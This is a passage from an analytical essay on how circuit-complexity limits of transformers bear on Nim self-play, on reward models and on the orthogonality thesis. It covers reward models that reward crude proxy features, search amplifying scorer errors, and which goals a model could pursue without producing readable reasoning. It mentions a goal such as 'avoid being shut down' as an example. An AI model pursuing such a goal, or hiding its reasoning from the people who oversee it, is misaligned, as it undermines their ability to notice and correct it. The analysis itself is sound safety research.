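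Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments with five heaps. In the first, they replaced the network with look-up tables and kept the rest of the training unchanged. The move table was about 80 percent accurate, about twice as accurate as the network, but the table of position values was no better than the network. In the second, each player could take objects only from certain heaps. The best strategy in that game is to take one object at a time, which does not involve parity, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. These results suggest that parity is the main difficulty, although the move table's remaining errors must come from self-play.

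An expressivity limit cannot explain the failure, because the network was an LSTM, and LSTMs can compute parity at any length. Seven heaps also contain at most 49 objects, so a small threshold circuit would be enough. In experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues, an LSTM learned parity from only a few dozen correctly labeled examples. In self-play, the network labels a position as winning or losing according to how the game ended, and early in training both players make many mistakes, which can make the labels wrong. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network doing no better than guessing on parity.

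Riis (2024) gave a different explanation in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*. He proved that networks with constant depth and constant precision are in AC0, so they cannot evaluate Nim positions when the number of heaps is unbounded. This is correct, but his theorem covers recurrent networks only if they make a fixed number of updates, and the LSTM in the experiments made more updates on larger boards. The theorem also does not rule out success with seven heaps.

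Riis proved that a network that also sees recent positions can in principle play perfectly within AC0, with the help of a special search strategy. Suppose a player has just left heaps of 3, 5 and 6, where every binary column has an even number of ones, and the opponent reduces the 6 to 1. The change from 110 to 001 flips all three digits, so every column now has an odd number of ones. The player can tell this from the changed heap without recounting the columns, and can make them even again by reducing the 5 to 2. The previous position serves as a stored intermediate result. Riis leaves open whether training can find such a solution.

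### Models that score other models

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they often use a reward model, a second network that scores the first one's answers. They usually train it on people's comparisons between answers. The standard type reads a question and an answer and produces a score in one forward pass, so the same limits apply to it. If people prefer correct answers, and correctness depends on a computation outside TC0, the score cannot match their preferences on every input.

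At realistic lengths this rules out less. A deep scorer could still track five objects, for example, but not repeat SHA-256 thousands of times.

The form of the answer also affects what a single-pass scorer can check. If an answer lists the arrangement of the objects after every permutation, the scorer can compare every line with the one before it in parallel. The same works for any computation written out in full, because each step depends on only a few earlier entries. A single-pass scorer can therefore verify an answer to any problem in P in constant depth if the answer includes every step, even when the scorer could not solve the problem itself.

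A reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score can carry out steps that don't fit in one forward pass. With polynomially many chain-of-thought tokens, it can apply any criterion in P. Whether it does so reliably depends on its training.

A reward model's limits can affect the goals of the model trained on its scores. If the reward model cannot detect a difference between two answers, training cannot reward the better answer for that difference. If the reward model relies on a simpler feature, training rewards that feature. For example, a reward model might judge a layered criterion by the share of conditions an answer meets, as the transformers did with basic skills. Training would then teach the model to meet as many conditions as possible, including ones that don't matter.

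### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He allowed for exceptions, such as a system too simple to store a complicated goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, stated a stronger form, which holds that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond the computational tractability of the goal itself. If a very capable agent could work out how to bring about some strange outcome in return for a large payment, an agent that wanted the outcome for its own sake could do it equally well.

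Yudkowsky's version thus already excludes intractable goals, and theorems about transformers could at most change which goals count as intractable. Arguably they do, at least for a single forward pass. Everything a log-precision transformer computes before it writes its next token is in TC0, so any criterion it applies within that pass is too. If the criterion its developers intended is outside TC0, the network has to apply a different one that agrees with it on only some inputs.

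On this view, a network's possible objectives depend partly on its depth, because a deeper network can apply criteria that a shallower one can only approximate. Training may also find a much cruder approximation than the limit requires, as in the experiment with basic skills. And a model that pursues a goal with a long chain of dependent conditions has to write out intermediate results, which gives people a chance to notice what it is doing. The limits would therefore matter for safety even if they did not affect the orthogonality thesis.

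These limits restrict only the amount of serial computation, not the content of a goal, so nothing in circuit complexity makes harmful goals harder to apply than harmless ones. "Avoid being shut down" and "tell the user the truth" can both be easy to judge in ordinary cases and require long calculations in unusual ones.

### Agents that act over many steps

An agent that runs many forward passes can apply its criterion over several of them. Each pass only has to compute the next step, as when a model tracks five objects in a chain of thought. With polynomially many tokens, the agent can evaluate any criterion in P and find an optimal policy for any explicitly listed Markov decision process.

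Even an agent that writes no reasoning gains serial steps, because it reads its own earlier actions and their results, as the Nim player that remembers the previous position does. The world can also do some of the computation. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues discuss Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Only eight rules define it, yet predicting a cell's color many steps ahead is P-complete. An agent that can start the process and observe the result doesn't have to predict it.

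Agents can also avoid situations they cannot judge. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, who wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, who plays correctly in every position. In their example, a game of Nim starts with one heap of two objects and 100 heaps of one. A program can quickly memorize the winning first move, taking both objects from the larger heap. Playing correctly from an arbitrary later position requires computing the parity of up to 100 heaps. In games that give a player more control, a champion might never need an expert's knowledge, because it can steer the game toward positions it understands.

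These workarounds sometimes fail. An agent may have to act before it has time to write out its reasoning, and it cannot learn from the result of an irreversible action before taking it. Its developers may also delete its notes or limit their length. In these cases, the limits on a single pass apply again, at least in part.

Both arguments can be right, because the first concerns what a network can compute between two tokens and the second concerns a system that includes the network, its text and its surroundings. The orthogonality thesis is about possible agents, and a transformer that generates tokens is one of them. Such an agent can in principle evaluate any criterion in P, so the theorems on fixed depth provide no counterexample to Bostrom's thesis, nor to Yudkowsky's if tractability means what the whole system can compute. The theorems do restrict which goals a model can pursue without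 producing readable text, and the extent of the restriction depends on the model's depth.

The thesis also leaves open which goals training produces because, like a theorem on expressivity, it concerns what can exist. What can exist may be far from what training produces. In Nim, for example, a tiny circuit can play perfectly, but self-play did not produce a perfect player for seven heaps.

### Approximate pursuit and uncomputable goals

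Most of the limits concern computing the exact answer on every input. A system can pursue a goal without meeting that standard. A strong chess program plays to win even though it sometimes misses the best move, and people also have goals without always choosing perfectly.

How well approximation works depends on the goal. In a layered criterion, the share of satisfied conditions helps predict whether the criterion is met, but less reliably as layers are added. Zhou and Riis note that seeing part of a chess board usually gives some indication of who is winning. In Nim, a partial view can give no indication, because a single hidden heap can change who is winning. In the worst case, only a serial method can approximate the circuit game of Liu, Preechakul and colleagues well.

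Approximations also become riskier when a system searches for the options with the highest scores. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives a very high score to one option in a thousand. Someone who checks ten ordinary options will probably see no errors. A search through a million options will find about a thousand of them and rank them above most of the good options.

Some goals require more than any algorithm can compute. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether it eventually stops. So no system can fully achieve a goal such as "approve exactly those programs that never stop", however many layers or tokens it has. An agent can still represent this goal and pursue it in part, by rejecting programs it has seen stop and approving those it can prove will run forever, but there will always be programs it cannot decide.

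In other cases, an agent can keep making progress but may never know whether it has finished. For example, no algorithm can find, for every text, the shortest program that prints it. An agent with this goal can find shorter and shorter programs and check that each one works, but it cannot in general prove that no shorter one exists. Yudkowsky's condition excludes the exact versions of such goals for every agent, including people, so this limit is not specific to transformers.
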